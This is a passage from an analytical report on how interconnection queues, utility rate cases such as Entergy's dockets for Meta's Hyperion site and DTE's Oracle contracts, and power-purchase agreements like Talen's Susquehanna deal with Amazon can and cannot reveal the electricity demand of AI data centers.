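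MISO was one of the first to respond. Interconnection.fyi's *Queue Update* reports that on July 20 MISO announced a separate fast-track study for large loads and the power plants that would serve them, along with a transmission service that it could interrupt. PJM's later proposal to review loads and power plants jointly resembles ERCOT's move to batches.

These changes could give analysts more information if the grid operators keep listing generators individually. When a data center applies together with a dedicated power plant, the plant's public entry may reveal the location and approximate size of a load that the grid operator keeps confidential. FERC has dealt separately with data centers that share a site with a power plant. If MISO's proposed public dashboard contains only regional totals, outsiders will be able to follow the growth of the queue, as in Texas, but not find a particular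 project in it. NYISO's proposal to post summaries of the upgrades that projects require would be more useful for locating sites, because the positions of substations and lines are known.

### What an entry can support, and what a total can

An individual queue entry, where an analyst can obtain one, is good evidence that someone wanted a certain amount of power at a certain place. The location is usually the most reliable field, since moving the connection point can mean restarting the study. The capacity is closer to the maximum planned grid supply than to a forecast of demand, and the start date is the one the applicant hopes for until the utility has worked out which lines it needs to build. An entry is very weak evidence of who will use the computers, and some applicants may not have found a tenant when they apply.

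An entry is stronger evidence at later stages of the process. A request with no completed study is evidence only that a developer is considering the site. Signed agreements, financial security and an order to start construction make it likely that someone will build there, though perhaps at a smaller size. Approval to energize comes only when construction is finished, after which the main uncertainty is how quickly the site will fill up. A missing entry proves nothing in Texas, because ERCOT does not publish individual loads. A site can also be too small for the process, generate its own power or lie outside ERCOT's territory.

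A queue total is evidence of how many developers want power and how easily they can request it. It can justify a closer look at a region, and a sudden change can show how developers responded to a new fee or deadline. But it can't be used to estimate the number of chips. If data centers made up 90% of the 474 GW and were all AI sites, building them would cost about $12 trillion on Epoch AI's estimates, more than a third of annual US economic output. The roughly 9 GW approved to energize is a better upper limit on what large loads in ERCOT's process could draw from the Texas grid in spring 2026, and it includes crypto mines and factories as well as AI data centers.

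## Utility filings and service contracts

A regulated utility that wants to build a power plant for a data center and add the cost to all its customers' bills has to persuade a state commission that the spending is justified. The arguments for and against go into a case file, or docket, that the public can partly read. A docket usually concerns one site, so it can show the equipment and schedule of a particular campus, which the Texas queue totals cannot. But the commission may keep the most useful numbers secret.

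### Why utilities have to file

Most electric utilities have a local monopoly. Because customers can't switch to a competitor when prices rise, a state commission sets the rates and decides which investments the utility may charge for. BIZ Magazine reports that when Louisiana's commission finds a project to be in the public interest, its costs can become eligible for recovery from the utility's customers as a whole. Entergy, the state's largest electric utility, asked for that finding in almost every request to build new infrastructure in 2025.

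Utilities normally charge each class of customer according to a published tariff. A special contract with a data center changes the terms for that one customer, and regulators again want to know whether other customers will pay for the change.

An application includes sworn testimony from the utility's staff, with contracts and engineering documents attached as exhibits. In a contested case, consumer groups, environmental organizations and industrial customers can join as intervenors, which lets them file testimony and send the utility written questions that it has to answer. These questions mostly concern cost, but answering them often requires the utility to disclose how much capacity the customer wants, when its demand will grow, how long it has committed to stay and which substations it needs.

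### Three gas plants for one customer

A docket can disclose a lot about a data center without giving its size, as in the case of Meta's Hyperion site in Richland Parish, Louisiana. Entergy Louisiana asked for approval of the infrastructure to serve it in docket U-37425. The case title mentions only a customer project in north Louisiana, but the Louisiana Public Service Commission's *Referral of Interlocutory Ruling to Commissioners for Immediate Review* identifies the customer as Laidley LLC, a subsidiary of Meta. Entergy wanted to build three gas plants totaling 2,262 MW, a 500-kilovolt transmission line and new substations.

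Much of the detail comes from *Direct Testimony and Exhibits of Catherine Kunkel* (Kunkel, 2025), given on behalf of two nonprofit opponents, the Alliance for Affordable Energy and the Union of Concerned Scientists. According to her testimony, two plants next to the data center are planned to start in December 2028, and a third, at Entergy's Waterford site, in December 2029. The electric service agreement she describes runs for 15 years and allows up to three five-year extensions. Its minimum monthly charges are meant to cover the annual costs of the plants and most of the other new equipment during the first 15 years.

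The public version of the testimony redacts the data center's demand in megawatts. Kunkel could read the number because intervenors had access to confidential material, but she could not publish it. The redactions also cover the site's share of Entergy's total load, its size relative to Entergy's largest existing customer, and its expected load factor (average demand as a percentage of peak demand).

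In February 2025 Entergy disclosed that Meta had enlarged the project, but the amount of the increase is also redacted. In late March, Entergy said in answers to intervenors' questions that it and the customer had not yet agreed on the additional terms. Kunkel objected that the commission could not properly assess a proposal based on an unfinished contract. Entergy argued that the agreement did not need the commission's approval because it merely applied an existing tariff.

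In August 2025 Entergy reached a settlement with the commission's staff, Walmart, the Sierra Club and a renewable energy association, according to Entergy Louisiana's *Joint Motion for Approval of Settlement Pursuant to Rule 57* (2025). Part of that filing was also sealed. The commission approved the settlement on August 20 over the objections of environmental, consumer and industrial groups, according to S&P Global's *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center* (2025). The Lens, a New Orleans news outlet, reported that the vote was 4–1 and that the plants would cost $3.2 billion and the line $550 million.

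### What the Louisiana file reveals about Hyperion

Hyperion's load is redacted in the docket. The gas plants' combined capacity of 2,262 MW is a reasonable guess at the project's scale, but not a measurement of its demand. When Meta increased its planned load, Entergy added transmission equipment to its proposal but no generators, so the plants' capacity can't have matched the site's demand both before and after the increase.

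Utilities need more generating capacity than their expected peak demand, in case plants break down, so 2,262 MW of plants would reliably serve a somewhat smaller load. But Entergy planned to buy some of the site's energy on the wholesale market and already owned other power plants, so the load could also be larger. The Lens reported that the data center would use twice as much power as New Orleans on a hot summer day. This supports an estimate in gigawatts but can't show whether the load is closer to 2 or 3 GW.

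Kunkel reports that the initial 15-year term of the service agreement runs through November 30, 2041, so it should start around December 1, 2026, two years before the first new gas plants are completed. An analyst who used the plants' completion dates would probably date the site's first electricity use too late. The start date doesn't establish that the site was drawing much power by then, and the schedule for increasing its demand was not public.

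The rate schedule is a smaller clue. Entergy planned to serve the site under a tariff for large customers with a high load factor, so it expected fairly constant power use. Training centers, busy inference centers and chemical plants can all use power that way.

None of the equipment in the application is specific to AI. Kunkel's testimony does not give a chip count, a split between training and inference, or a schedule for any model. The commission did not need these details to decide whether the plants were necessary and who would pay for them. Neither Meta nor Laidley took part directly in the proceedings, according to News From The States' *Entergy Louisiana gains regulatory approval*. Kunkel found that Entergy had taken its statements about the project's economic benefits from Meta without evaluating them independently.

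### Seven more plants and a second subsidiary

On March 25, 2026, Entergy applied to build more infrastructure in docket U-37882. The legal notice, Entergy Louisiana (2026), refers to "a new customer" with a proposed facility in northeast Louisiana. That customer was Meta again, this time through a subsidiary called Evest LLC. A search of legal notices for Meta or Laidley would have missed this one, although Entergy named Meta in its press release. The release describes seven gas plants totaling more than 5,200 MW, about 240 miles of 500-kilovolt lines and battery storage at three locations.

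Each of the seven plants has a capacity of 754 MW, the same as the first three, so all ten would have a combined capacity of 7,540 MW. Press accounts often treat the 5.2 GW of new plants as the new data center's demand, which repeats the problem with the first application. Straight Arrow News' *In race for AI data centers* reports that Evest agreed to cover the costs for 20 years. Meta had bought 1,400 acres next to its existing 2,250 in February, a month before the application, so the land purchase was an earlier sign of expansion than the docket.

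In April 2026 the commission voted 4–1 to speed up its review of the second application, finishing in under eight months and without the usual recommendation from an administrative law judge, according to WWNO's *Advocates cite lack of transparency, rising costs* (2026). Intervenors still took part. Burgess (2026), a filing for the same two nonprofit groups, includes public versions of testimony from two expert witnesses.

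The groups also subpoenaed Meta for evidence about jobs, economic impact and the site's power demand. A judge recommended that Meta comply, but on August 12 the commissioners voted 3–1 to release it from the subpoenas, as WWNO's *Louisiana PSC kills ruling* (2026) reported. The documents might have shown how Meta arrived at the capacity it requested. This is harder to learn from the utility, which mostly passes on what its customer provides.

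As of early December 2026, the commission planned to vote on the seven plants on December 16. Opponents have asked a court to stop the vote, saying the commission adopted the faster procedure without informing the public (Hawkins, 2026, *Groups ask judge to halt Louisiana PSC vote*).

A docket can also become outdated after approval. In Alliance for Affordable Energy's *Motion for Investigation of the New Financial Arrangement of Meta Platforms LLC*, the two nonprofits asked the commission to examine a change in Hyperion's financing that came after the commission's August 2025 vote. To find out who controls a site, an analyst needs to check later filings and company accounts, even when the original case named the parent company.

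### The Michigan contracts

The Michigan utility DTE Electric applied for approval of two special contracts for a data center in Saline Township, near Ann Arbor. The application (DTE Electric, 2025) puts the site's maximum load at about 1.4 GW and identifies the customer as Green Chile Ventures LLC, which it describes as a subsidiary of Oracle. Its description of the customer does not mention OpenAI. The link to OpenAI comes from an announcement by Oracle, OpenAI and the developer Related Digital on October 30, 2025, the day before the date on DTE's application, according to the Michigan Public Service Commission's *MPSC approves DTE Electric energy contracts for data center* (2025).

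DTE's public testimony gives the terms in unusual detail. Demand would begin in January 2027 and reach its maximum by December 2027. The customer can't reduce the maximum but can delay the ramp by up to 12 months in total, so full demand might not arrive until December 2028. The contract for electric service lasts until February 2045 and allows two ten-year renewals, whereas DTE's standard agreement for a new industrial customer lasts five years.

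Every month, Green Chile must pay demand charges on at least 80% of the capacity in its schedule. Once the schedule reaches 1.4 GW, it will pay for 1,120 MW even if it uses almost nothing. If Green Chile finished its ramp in December 2027 and ended the contract three years later, it would owe 84 months of minimum charges, enough to complete ten years of payments. After ten years, the termination payment falls to 24 months of charges. Oracle guarantees these obligations as the parent company.

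These terms make the contract much stronger evidence of a real project than a request in a queue, because a speculator would have to pay heavily for unused power. They don't prove that the customer will use the full 1.4 GW, since a company that expects its demand to grow may accept several years of minimum payments to secure capacity.

A separate contract requires Green Chile to pay for battery storage with a capacity up to the site's maximum load. DTE abbreviates this energy storage agreement as ESA, which is also Entergy's abbreviation for its electric service agreement, so a keyword search can turn up the wrong document. DTE has to submit each storage project for approval and identify those it is building for the data center. In a later order, the Michigan Public Service Commission lists three of them, called Cold Creek, Fish Creek and Pine River. Their progress is some evidence of whether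 DTE is still preparing for the full load.

Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.4 for an operator like Oracle, so 1.4 GW of facility power would mean about 1 GW of IT power. That would run around 480,000 Blackwell chips under the assumptions in the first section. DTE testified that the site's purpose is to manage, store, process and distribute data, which would be true of almost any data center.

DTE's contracts for the data center were heavily redacted, and outsiders had less opportunity to test the utility's claims than in Louisiana. Michigan law allows the commission to approve a rate change without notice or a hearing if it will not raise the cost of service to customers, and DTE requested approval on that basis. Residents and some lawmakers asked instead for a contested case, which would have allowed intervenors to question DTE's witnesses. The commission granted DTE's request on December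 18, 2025, with conditions. One requires DTE, in an energy emergency, to cut the data center's supply before interrupting service to other customers.

| | Hyperion, first application | Saline |
|---|---|---|
| Customer and parent | Laidley LLC, Meta | Green Chile Ventures LLC, Oracle |
| Maximum load | Redacted | About 1.4 GW |
| New resources | 2,262 MW of gas plants | Up to about 1.4 GW of battery storage |
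| Start of service | Around December 2026, by inference | January 2027 |
| Full load | Not public | December 2027, or up to a year later |
| Initial contract | 15 years | About 19 years |
| Minimum payment | Set to recover most new costs | 80% of contracted capacity |
| Outside testimony | Yes | No |

### Arguments for secrecy and disclosure

Companies usually argue that they need confidentiality to protect trade secrets. Meta's lawyers said the subpoenaed documents could reveal proprietary information or technologies and expose the company to business risks, according to WWNO. They also argued that the commission did not need the documents to decide the case. The concern about trade secrets is plausible for a detailed ramp schedule, which would let a competitor estimate when a new cluster of chips will be ready.

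Companies and local officials also say that secrecy lets them negotiate freely, according to Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026). Landowners may charge more if they know the buyer is a wealthy technology company, and a utility that publishes a concession to one customer can expect the next to ask for it. In WVTF's *Data center water fight spotlights non-disclosure agreements* (2026), defenders of nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) say the agreements help companies trust local authorities with proprietary information. Another argument for secrecy is that substation layouts and protection settings could help someone attack the grid. This argument is less persuasive for a site's total demand, because anyone can see a large data center and the lines that feed it.

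Advocates of disclosure argue that ratepayers can't judge a deal whose terms they can't see. Logan Burke, director of the Alliance for Affordable Energy, told Louisiana's commissioners that they needed Meta's information because Entergy had defended the project largely by its economic benefits. The 15-year contract lends some support to this argument, because Entergy's gas plants are expected to last 30 years. If Meta left after the initial term, about 48% of the plants' total cost to customers would remain unpaid in 2041. Kunkel also warned in 2025 that construction costs could exceed the estimates. By November 2026, one of the three approved plants was over its original budget (Hawkins, 2026, *Entergy's Meta gas plant costs soar as utility seeks approval*).

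In Michigan, the main advocate was Attorney General Dana Nessel, who asked the commission to reopen the case because, in her view, DTE had not fully accepted the conditions meant to protect other customers (Michigan Attorney General, *AG Nessel Files Motion to Reopen ‘Conditional Approval’*, 2026). The commission unanimously rejected her requests in March 2026. Its chair, Dan Scripps, had earlier told Planet Detroit (2025) that the commission had read all the redacted material and ensured that other customers would not bear the costs.

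That answer addresses whether anyone checked the contracts, but the public still has to trust the regulator's judgment. The comparison between the two states also weakens the case for redacting a site's size. Oracle let DTE publish the maximum load and ramp dates for Saline, so a company can evidently build a large AI site with these figures public. There is a stronger case for redacting prices, equipment designs and the reasons for a company's schedule.

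### How common are nondisclosure agreements?

NDAs with local officials hide the early contacts, land deals and permit applications that come before a utility case. The most cited evidence is a study by Eric Bonds, a sociologist at the University of Mary Washington in Virginia, and a research partner. They found NDAs in at least 25 of 31 cases. Michigan Public describes the cases as data center projects, while Quartz (2026) describes them as localities with proposed or existing data centers. Quartz is probably right, because FXBG Advance's *Local Jurisdictions Have Signed Non-Disclosure Agreements with Data Center Companies* reports the team's results by county, and several counties had signed more than one agreement.

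Some of the agreements conceal even the other party's identity. Caroline County released one with the company's name redacted, and Culpeper County signed one with an entity identified only as "The Company".

Virginia has an exceptionally large data center industry, so its figure may not represent the country. Quartz also describes an NBC News review of more than 30 proposals in 14 states, which found that in most cases local officials had signed NDAs and worked with apparent shell companies. In *‘Out of the conversation’*, Turner (2026) reports that records requests to Pennsylvania municipalities hosting nine proposals in the governor's fast-track program turned up four municipalities that had signed NDAs. Officials in a fifth municipality stopped responding. None of these samples is random, and reporters may have chosen proposals that were already controversial, but together they suggest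 that NDAs are a normal part of large projects.

The use of nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) may be starting to decline. Microsoft announced in March 2026 that it would stop using NDAs with local governments, according to Bisnow, a real estate news outlet. In August, Pennsylvania's governor banned them for data center projects at agencies he oversees, and legislators in several other states have introduced bills to impose similar bans.

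Even if a county has signed an NDA, the utility may still be free to name the customer in its own case before the state commission. When local records contain only an unfamiliar company name, an analyst can search the commission's dockets for that name or the site's location. Dockets in Louisiana and Michigan both named the parent company, although the utilities withheld other information.

### From an engineering letter to a service agreement

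Utilities often announce how much data center capacity they have "under contract", but the contracts can involve very different commitments. Dominion, whose territory includes the world's largest concentration of data centers, divides its contracts into three stages.

A Dominion Energy customer starts with an engineering letter of authorization. According to Dominion, this letter lets it spend 9 to 12 months working out what equipment the site needs, what it will cost and when power could be available. The customer can then drop the project, and Dominion does not count these letters as firm load. A construction letter of authorization allows Dominion to start building the connection. The last stage is the electric service agreement.

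Data Center Dynamics' *Dominion Energy nearly doubles data center capacity under contract to 40GW* gives the amounts at each stage in late 2024.

| Stage | GW | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering letter | 26 | 65% |
| Construction letter | 5 | 13% |
| Electric service agreement | 9 | 23% |

Nearly two-thirds of the 40 GW "under contract" came from customers who could still withdraw after a study. Engineering letters had also grown fastest, from 8 GW in July 2024, while service agreements rose by only 1 GW. The letters reached 30.1 GW by July 2025, according to Dominion Energy's *Data Center Forecasting*.

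Dominion's total was more than 48 GW in December 2025, and the company had added over 5 GW by August 2026, according to *Dominion Energy Secures Over 5GW of New Contracted Data Center Capacity* (Oladimeji, 2026). Without a breakdown by stage, an analyst can't tell how much of that increase is firmly committed.

### Contracted capacity, energized capacity and actual demand

Even after a customer signs a service agreement, its contracted capacity, energized capacity and actual demand can differ widely. Suppose half of the Saline campus were open in January 2028 and its demand peaked at 500 MW that month. If DTE's schedule had held, the contracted capacity would be 1,400 MW and the energized capacity perhaps 700 MW. Green Chile would pay demand charges on 1,120 MW. Estimating the number of working chips from the contracted capacity would give nearly three times the correct number, and even the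 billed demand would be more than twice the actual peak.

Figures from Virginia suggest that large gaps of this kind are normal. Dominion Energy (2023) reported that it had connected 81 data centers with a total capacity of 3.5 GW since 2019. Yet between 2018 and 2022, the peak demand of all data centers in its territory rose by only about 1.7 GW, less than half the new capacity, to 2.767 GW. The comparison is rough because some connections may date from early 2023, after the last demand figure, and demand at older sites may have changed.

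Most of the gap between contracted capacity and actual demand should close as sites fill up. Dominion's chief executive said data centers used to take four or five years to grow into their capacity but now take closer to two or three, according to Bisnow's *Dominion Energy Will Connect 15 New Data Centers In Virginia This Year*. Some of the gap is permanent, because operators want spare capacity for hot days, equipment failures and future computers. By 2024 data center demand in Dominion's territory had reached 3,514 MW, still 39% of the 9 GW in service agreements. Dominion cautions in its forecasting slides that capacity requests and demand are very different.

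### Why utilities may prefer a high forecast

Utilities have a financial interest in their forecasts of data center growth, so these forecasts are not independent evidence. Under traditional regulation, a utility recovers its fuel costs with little profit but earns an approved return on the money it invests in plants and equipment. A higher forecast can justify more investment and therefore higher profits. For example, DTE's testimony shows that Green Chile's payments for DTE-owned batteries include the utility's authorized rate of return.

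In the Louisiana case, Entergy argued that its other customers would benefit even if Meta left in 2041, because they could use Meta's gas plants instead of four generators that Entergy would otherwise have to build between 2041 and 2044. That argument depends on how fast other demand grows. Kunkel objected that the four generators were not in Entergy's latest long-term plan and that the company had done no resource modeling to show they were needed.

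Entergy's assumed growth rate is redacted, but Kunkel compared it with a 2023 forecast for MISO, the regional grid operator, of 0.94% a year in the zone that includes Entergy's territory. At that rate, demand would rise about 19% from 2025 to 2044, compared with 46% at 2% a year. Kunkel found that if demand followed the lower forecast and Entergy didn't need two of the four generators, roughly half of the claimed savings would disappear. She was testifying for groups that opposed the plants, and the 2023 forecast predates much of the recent growth in data centers, so it may be too low. Even so, a small change in a distant forecast can decide whether a project appears to save ratepayers money.

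Utilities also face risks from overestimating demand. A commission can refuse to let a utility charge customers for an unnecessary plant, and investors may lose money if a large customer never arrives. Underestimating demand can leave a utility without enough power for the customers who do arrive. Long contracts with minimum payments reduce the risk of overbuilding for a particular site, so the utility has less to lose if its forecast of that site's demand is wrong. A forecast is more credible when the utility separates signed service agreements from engineering letters and scales down contracted capacity to match what similar customers have actually used.

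## Power-purchase agreements

Power-purchase agreements (PPAs) deal mainly with who will pay for a generator's output, while utility filings deal with how electricity will reach a data center. Technology companies often announce PPAs with a figure in megawatts, which the press may treat as the demand of an AI site. Whether the figure reflects that demand depends on what the seller has promised to deliver, and where.

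### What each kind of purchase establishes

A data center that takes electricity directly from a power plant next door, through a line on the plant's side of the grid connection, is called a co-located load. The line runs to one campus, so the agreement establishes where the electricity is used, and the equipment limits how much can flow there.

Most buyers get their power through the grid instead. The generator feeds its output into the grid, the buyer draws power somewhere else, and a supplier balances the two. The contract sets a quantity and a delivery period, but the delivery area may be a whole state or region.

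A virtual PPA involves no delivery at all. The generator sells its electricity on the wholesale market, and the two companies settle the difference between the market price and an agreed price:

Payment to generator = (agreed price − market price) × output

Under a virtual PPA with an agreed price of $60 per megawatt-hour (MWh), the buyer pays the generator $15 per MWh when the market price is $45. If the market price rises to $75, the generator pays the buyer $15 per MWh. The buyer's data centers still get electricity from local suppliers under separate contracts. A company with servers in Virginia can sign a virtual PPA with a wind farm in Oklahoma, and the amount of electricity the contract covers will depend on the wind there.

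Companies can also buy certificates, each representing the environmental benefit of one MWh of clean generation. The generator's owner can sell them separately from the electricity. A certificate records which generator produced the electricity and when, but contains no information about the buyer's consumption.

| Purchase | Place of consumption | Date of consumption | Amount consumed |
|---|---|---|---|
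| Physical delivery to an adjacent site | One campus | Earliest delivery date, if published | Upper limit |
| Delivery through the grid | A region, sometimes with a named site | Delivery period, which may not match a building's opening | Contract quantity, possibly spread over many sites |
| Virtual PPA | Not established | Not established | Not established; volume usually follows the generator |
| Certificates | Not established | Not established | At most a company-wide annual total, if the company buys exactly enough to match its use |

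One deal can combine several of these. Buyers under long-term contracts often receive the certificates along with the electricity, so adding certificate purchases to PPA volumes can count the same energy twice.

### A campus wired to a nuclear plant

Amazon's campus beside the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Luzerne County, Pennsylvania, began as a co-located load. The plant has two 1,260 MW reactors, and its main owner is the power producer Talen Energy. FERC's *Order Rejecting Amendments to Interconnection Service Agreement* (2024) traces the paperwork back to April 2021, when PJM filed an agreement to study connecting large data centers behind the plant's meter. Amazon was not linked to the site until almost three years later.

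In 2023 FERC accepted a revised connection agreement that allowed up to 150 MW of load behind each reactor, or 300 MW in total. A further revision in 2024 reduced the plant's capacity interconnection rights, which are the amount of dependable generating capacity it may offer to the grid. Both reactors lost 13 MW for performance reasons, and Unit 1 lost another 148 MW for the co-located load:

1,260 − 13 − 148 = 1,099 MW

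Unit 2 kept 1,247 MW. By comparing the two reactors, a reader could therefore see that the owner had set aside 148 MW of Unit 1's capacity for the campus, without any document from the data center. This was a reservation, so actual demand could have been much lower.

Talen named the buyer in March 2024, when it announced that it had sold its 960 MW Cumulus data center campus to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, with a long-term agreement for power from the plant, according to World Nuclear News' *Regulator rejects amended Susquehanna power agreement*. Together, the announcement and the connection agreement showed outsiders the site's owner, location, planned size and how much power it could take at that stage.

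PJM applied in June 2024 to raise the limit from 300 to 480 MW, after finding that the plant could send that much to the campus without a material effect on the transmission system. Anything above 480 MW would require grid upgrades. The campus was supposed to take no power from the grid, but diverting a plant's output changes how well the remaining lines can deliver electricity from other generators. PJM also disclosed in the application the plan to reach 960 MW eventually.

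Exelon and American Electric Power, which both own utilities, protested that the campus would depend on the grid without paying for it. During the dispute, Susquehanna confirmed that one reactor had gone offline in November 2023 and that the co-located facility had drawn grid power for several hours, details that were not in the agreements. The facility was therefore already running some equipment four months before Talen announced the sale. The order does not identify the equipment, which could have belonged to a data center or a cryptocurrency mine.

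In the protest, Exelon and American Electric Power also claimed that the arrangement could shift up to $140 million a year in costs to other customers. Susquehanna's witnesses explained that this was the annual bill for a 480 MW customer with average demand at 98% of its maximum. The 98% was assumed for the cost calculation, not measured, and is well above the 60–80% that Epoch AI considers typical.

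### FERC's rejection in November 2024

FERC rejected the amended agreement on November 1, 2024, on fairly narrow grounds. A grid operator that wants to depart from the standard connection agreement has to show that specific reliability concerns, novel legal issues or other unique factors make the changes necessary. Many of PJM's changes followed its general guidance for co-located projects, and other companies wanted similar deals. FERC concluded that PJM had not shown these terms were unique to Susquehanna. The earlier permission for 300 MW stayed in place.

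The commission did not settle whether the campus used the grid. Susquehanna said that an isolation breaker would disconnect the campus if its generation failed. Its opponents replied that the arrangement differed from ordinary service only in the position of the meter. The answer affects both the campus's charges and the records of its demand, because the amended agreement would have declared that the campus was not "network load", the demand that PJM includes in transmission planning and charges for network service. PJM's network-load figures would have omitted a site of up to 480 MW.

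The agreement provided for separate meters on the campus, so PJM and the local utility could have known how much power the campus used. Chairman Willie Phillips, who dissented, would have approved the agreement and required PJM to file regular reports on how it worked. Depending on their contents, those reports could have given outsiders a rare record of one site's operation over time.

The plant's owner challenged the decision in the federal appeals court for the Fifth Circuit, according to FERC. Talen and Amazon also found a way to expand that did not need FERC's approval.

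### The contract that replaced it

Talen Energy (2025) announced a new PPA in June 2025 for up to 1,920 MW through 2042, twice the planned size of the original campus. Deliveries are to reach the full amount by 2032. The power is for the campus next to the plant, but Talen may also deliver it to other Amazon sites in Pennsylvania.

The new arrangement moves the campus to the grid side of the plant's meter. Susquehanna sells its output to the PJM grid, Talen acts as Amazon's retail supplier, and the utility PPL Electric delivers the electricity. Power Magazine explains that Talen can serve Amazon with power from the grid. According to Energy Central's *Talen to sell Amazon 1.9 GW from Susquehanna nuclear plant*, this service doesn't require FERC approval.

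The announcement still names the campus, but the contract no longer establishes how much power goes there. If Amazon builds the 960 MW it originally planned, the other half of the contracted power must go to an expansion or other sites. If it builds less, other sites could take a larger share. Under the original arrangement, every major increase at the campus required a change to the plant's connection agreement, which the public could read. An increase may now appear only in PPL's planning documents or in a statement by one of the companies.

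The change improves one record because PPL can meter power that previously reached the campus without passing through its system, but outsiders can't see the readings. In its annual report for 2025, published in early 2026, Talen said the transition would begin in spring 2026 and finish in spring 2027. It had originally given only the 2026 date. On that schedule, the campus was between the two arrangements in December 2026, so neither contract alone would describe its supply.

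In May 2025 Constellation, which owns many of the country's nuclear plants, was also shifting its attention from data centers wired directly to its plants to projects connected to the grid, according to Reuters' *Constellation refocusing on grid-connected AI data center power projects* (2025). Sidley's *FERC Charts a New Path for Large Load Co-Location in PJM* reports that proposed co-location projects totaling nearly 8.5 GW had already requested studies in PJM by November 2024.

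### The records that FERC's new rules create

On December 18, 2025, FERC ordered PJM to write clear rules for co-located loads after finding that PJM's tariff did not explain their prices and conditions. A transmission customer acting for a co-located data center will have to choose among four services. FERC lists them in its summary of the order, and Beveridge & Diamond's *FERC Orders PJM to Create Clear Rules for Co-Located Data Centers* explains them. The meaning of the reserved megawatts differs by service.

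| Service | What the grid provides | What the reservation reveals about the site |
|---|---|---|
| Network service | Firm service, with the site's demand included in grid planning | A useful guide to its peak demand |
| Interim non-firm service | Interruptible service until the upgrades for network service are finished | The site may be able to operate before the grid is ready to serve it fully |
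| Firm contract demand | Firm service up to a chosen limit | The firm grid supply the site wants, which may be a fraction of its demand |
| Non-firm contract demand | Interruptible service up to a chosen limit | Very little, because the limit can be zero |

A campus with 1 GW of demand and a large power plant beside it might reserve 100 MW of firm contract demand. An analyst who treated the reservation as the site's facility power would underestimate it by a factor of ten. In a follow-up order on June 18, 2026, FERC confirmed that customers could reserve 0 MW of non-firm service, according to the National Law Review's *FERC Takes Further Action on Co-Located Load* (2026).

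The connection paperwork should be more informative. Before changing an existing plant's facilities to serve a co-located load, the owner must sign a study agreement with PJM, and then amend the plant's connection agreement. The owner must also notify PJM publicly and identify the transmission customer. That customer may be a utility or retail supplier, so its name may not identify the company using the computers. The owner can avoid naming a transmission customer by disconnecting the plant from the PJM grid and supplying the data center in isolation.

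FERC also told PJM to propose an annual report on the new services. FERC suggested including requests, megawatts of service and interruptions, but only by zone, so the report would have the same weakness as Texas's queue totals. PJM itself will know more, because customers using contract demand service must pay for some grid services according to their gross demand, which includes power from the adjacent generator. Even a site that reserves 0 MW will therefore need a figure for its total consumption.

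The same orders limit netting, in which a customer subtracts generation behind its meter from the load used to calculate transmission charges. A site with 200 MW of demand and 150 MW of generation could previously appear as 50 MW. The new limit is 50 MW of netting per location, so the same site would appear as 150 MW. Arrangements with a contract in place by December 18, 2025, can keep the old treatment for the term of that contract, so billing data may continue to understate demand at some older sites.

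Analysts may have to wait years before they can use all these records. PJM proposed starting the three new services on June 1, 2029, and FERC asked it to consider an earlier date.

### Contracts that name a reactor but no data center

Microsoft's agreement with Constellation supports the restart of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, now called the Crane Clean Energy Center. The contract names the generator but doesn't tie its output to a particular Microsoft data center. By October 2024, Constellation had ordered a main power transformer for the reactor, according to Reuters. Such evidence can help an analyst judge when the reactor will run, but Microsoft's data centers can open earlier or later.

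Meta's 20-year contract for the Clinton plant in Illinois covers the plant's entire output, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Constellation, Meta sign 20-year deal to source entire Illinois nuclear plant’s power* (2025). The quantity therefore depends on the size of the plant, not on the demand of a Meta building. Clinton was already supplying the grid, so Meta could start paying for its electricity without any new data center drawing power. Clinton and Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana are both in the region run by MISO, but that doesn't establish that the contract is for Hyperion.

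Amazon's agreement for the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland is also broad. Constellation announced in fall 2026 that the 20-year deal covered 690 MW, including 190 MW that upgrades would add between 2030 and 2032. A related supply agreement supports Amazon's operations across PJM's 13-state market. All the plant's electricity will continue to flow to the grid.

Google's deal shortly afterwards gives even less indication of where the buyer will use the power. It includes a 20-year contract for 890 MW of new capacity from upgrades at 11 reactors in three states, and a 15-year agreement for another 2,700 MW from plants in PJM. Constellation calls the second agreement a "financial structure" under which the plants continue to supply the PJM market. The announcement does not identify a data center for either part, or specify whether the 2,700 MW agreement settles price differences, as a virtual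 PPA does.

These contracts are reasonable evidence that a company expects to need a lot of electricity for many years and will pay for it. A contract limited to one region, such as one for Amazon's operations in PJM, also suggests where to look for sites. Microsoft's agreement with Constellation is much weaker evidence about any one campus than the original Susquehanna filings were about Amazon's campus.

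### Converting megawatts into energy

Annual energy is the average power multiplied by the 8,760 hours in a year. If Amazon takes the full contract amount from Talen around the clock:

1,920 MW × 8,760 hours = 16.8 million MWh, or 16.8 terawatt-hours (TWh)

If Amazon's sites instead averaged 60–80% of 1,920 MW, they would use 10.1 to 13.5 TWh a year. The published contract capacity doesn't indicate which estimate is closer to actual use, although Talen discloses that the agreement has minimum commitments.

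The plant's output shows why the contract does not measure physical flow. Talen Energy reports producing about 17 TWh at Susquehanna in 2025, and full deliveries to Amazon would equal almost all of that. Talen owns 90% of the plant, so when one reactor shuts down for its spring refueling, Talen's share of the other is only 1,134 MW. To supply 1,920 MW then, Talen would need at least 786 MW from elsewhere.

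Other kinds of generator need a different conversion. At an assumed 25% of its maximum output, the 250 MW solar project that Microsoft planned in Wisconsin would produce about 0.55 TWh a year, an average of 62.5 MW. Adding its 250 MW to a nuclear contract would count each megawatt equally, though the reactor produces several times more energy per megawatt.

### Why a company's contracts do not add up to its AI load

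Amazon's contracts for Susquehanna and Calvert Cliffs total 2,610 MW, but its AI demand may be lower. Both contracts could supply the same Pennsylvania data center, either at different times or for different parts of its demand. Neither reaches its full amount until the early 2030s. The electricity can also serve ordinary cloud computing, and the Calvert Cliffs agreement doesn't restrict its use to data centers.

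The total capacity of a company's PPAs is not an upper limit on its data centers' power use either, because many data centers buy power from a local utility under a tariff or special contract. Entergy supplies Hyperion's power, so a list of Meta's PPAs would omit one of its largest AI projects. A company that rents data center space may leave the electricity contract to its landlord. Power from a data center's own generators may not appear in any purchase agreement.

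The same problems affect totals for the industry. Amazon's two contracts and the two parts of Google's deal come to 6,200 MW:

| Buyer and source | Contracted MW | New capacity (MW) |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Susquehanna | 1,920 | 0 |
| Amazon, Calvert Cliffs | 690 | 190 |
| Google, reactor upgrades | 890 | 890 |
| Google, PJM plants | 2,700 | 0 |
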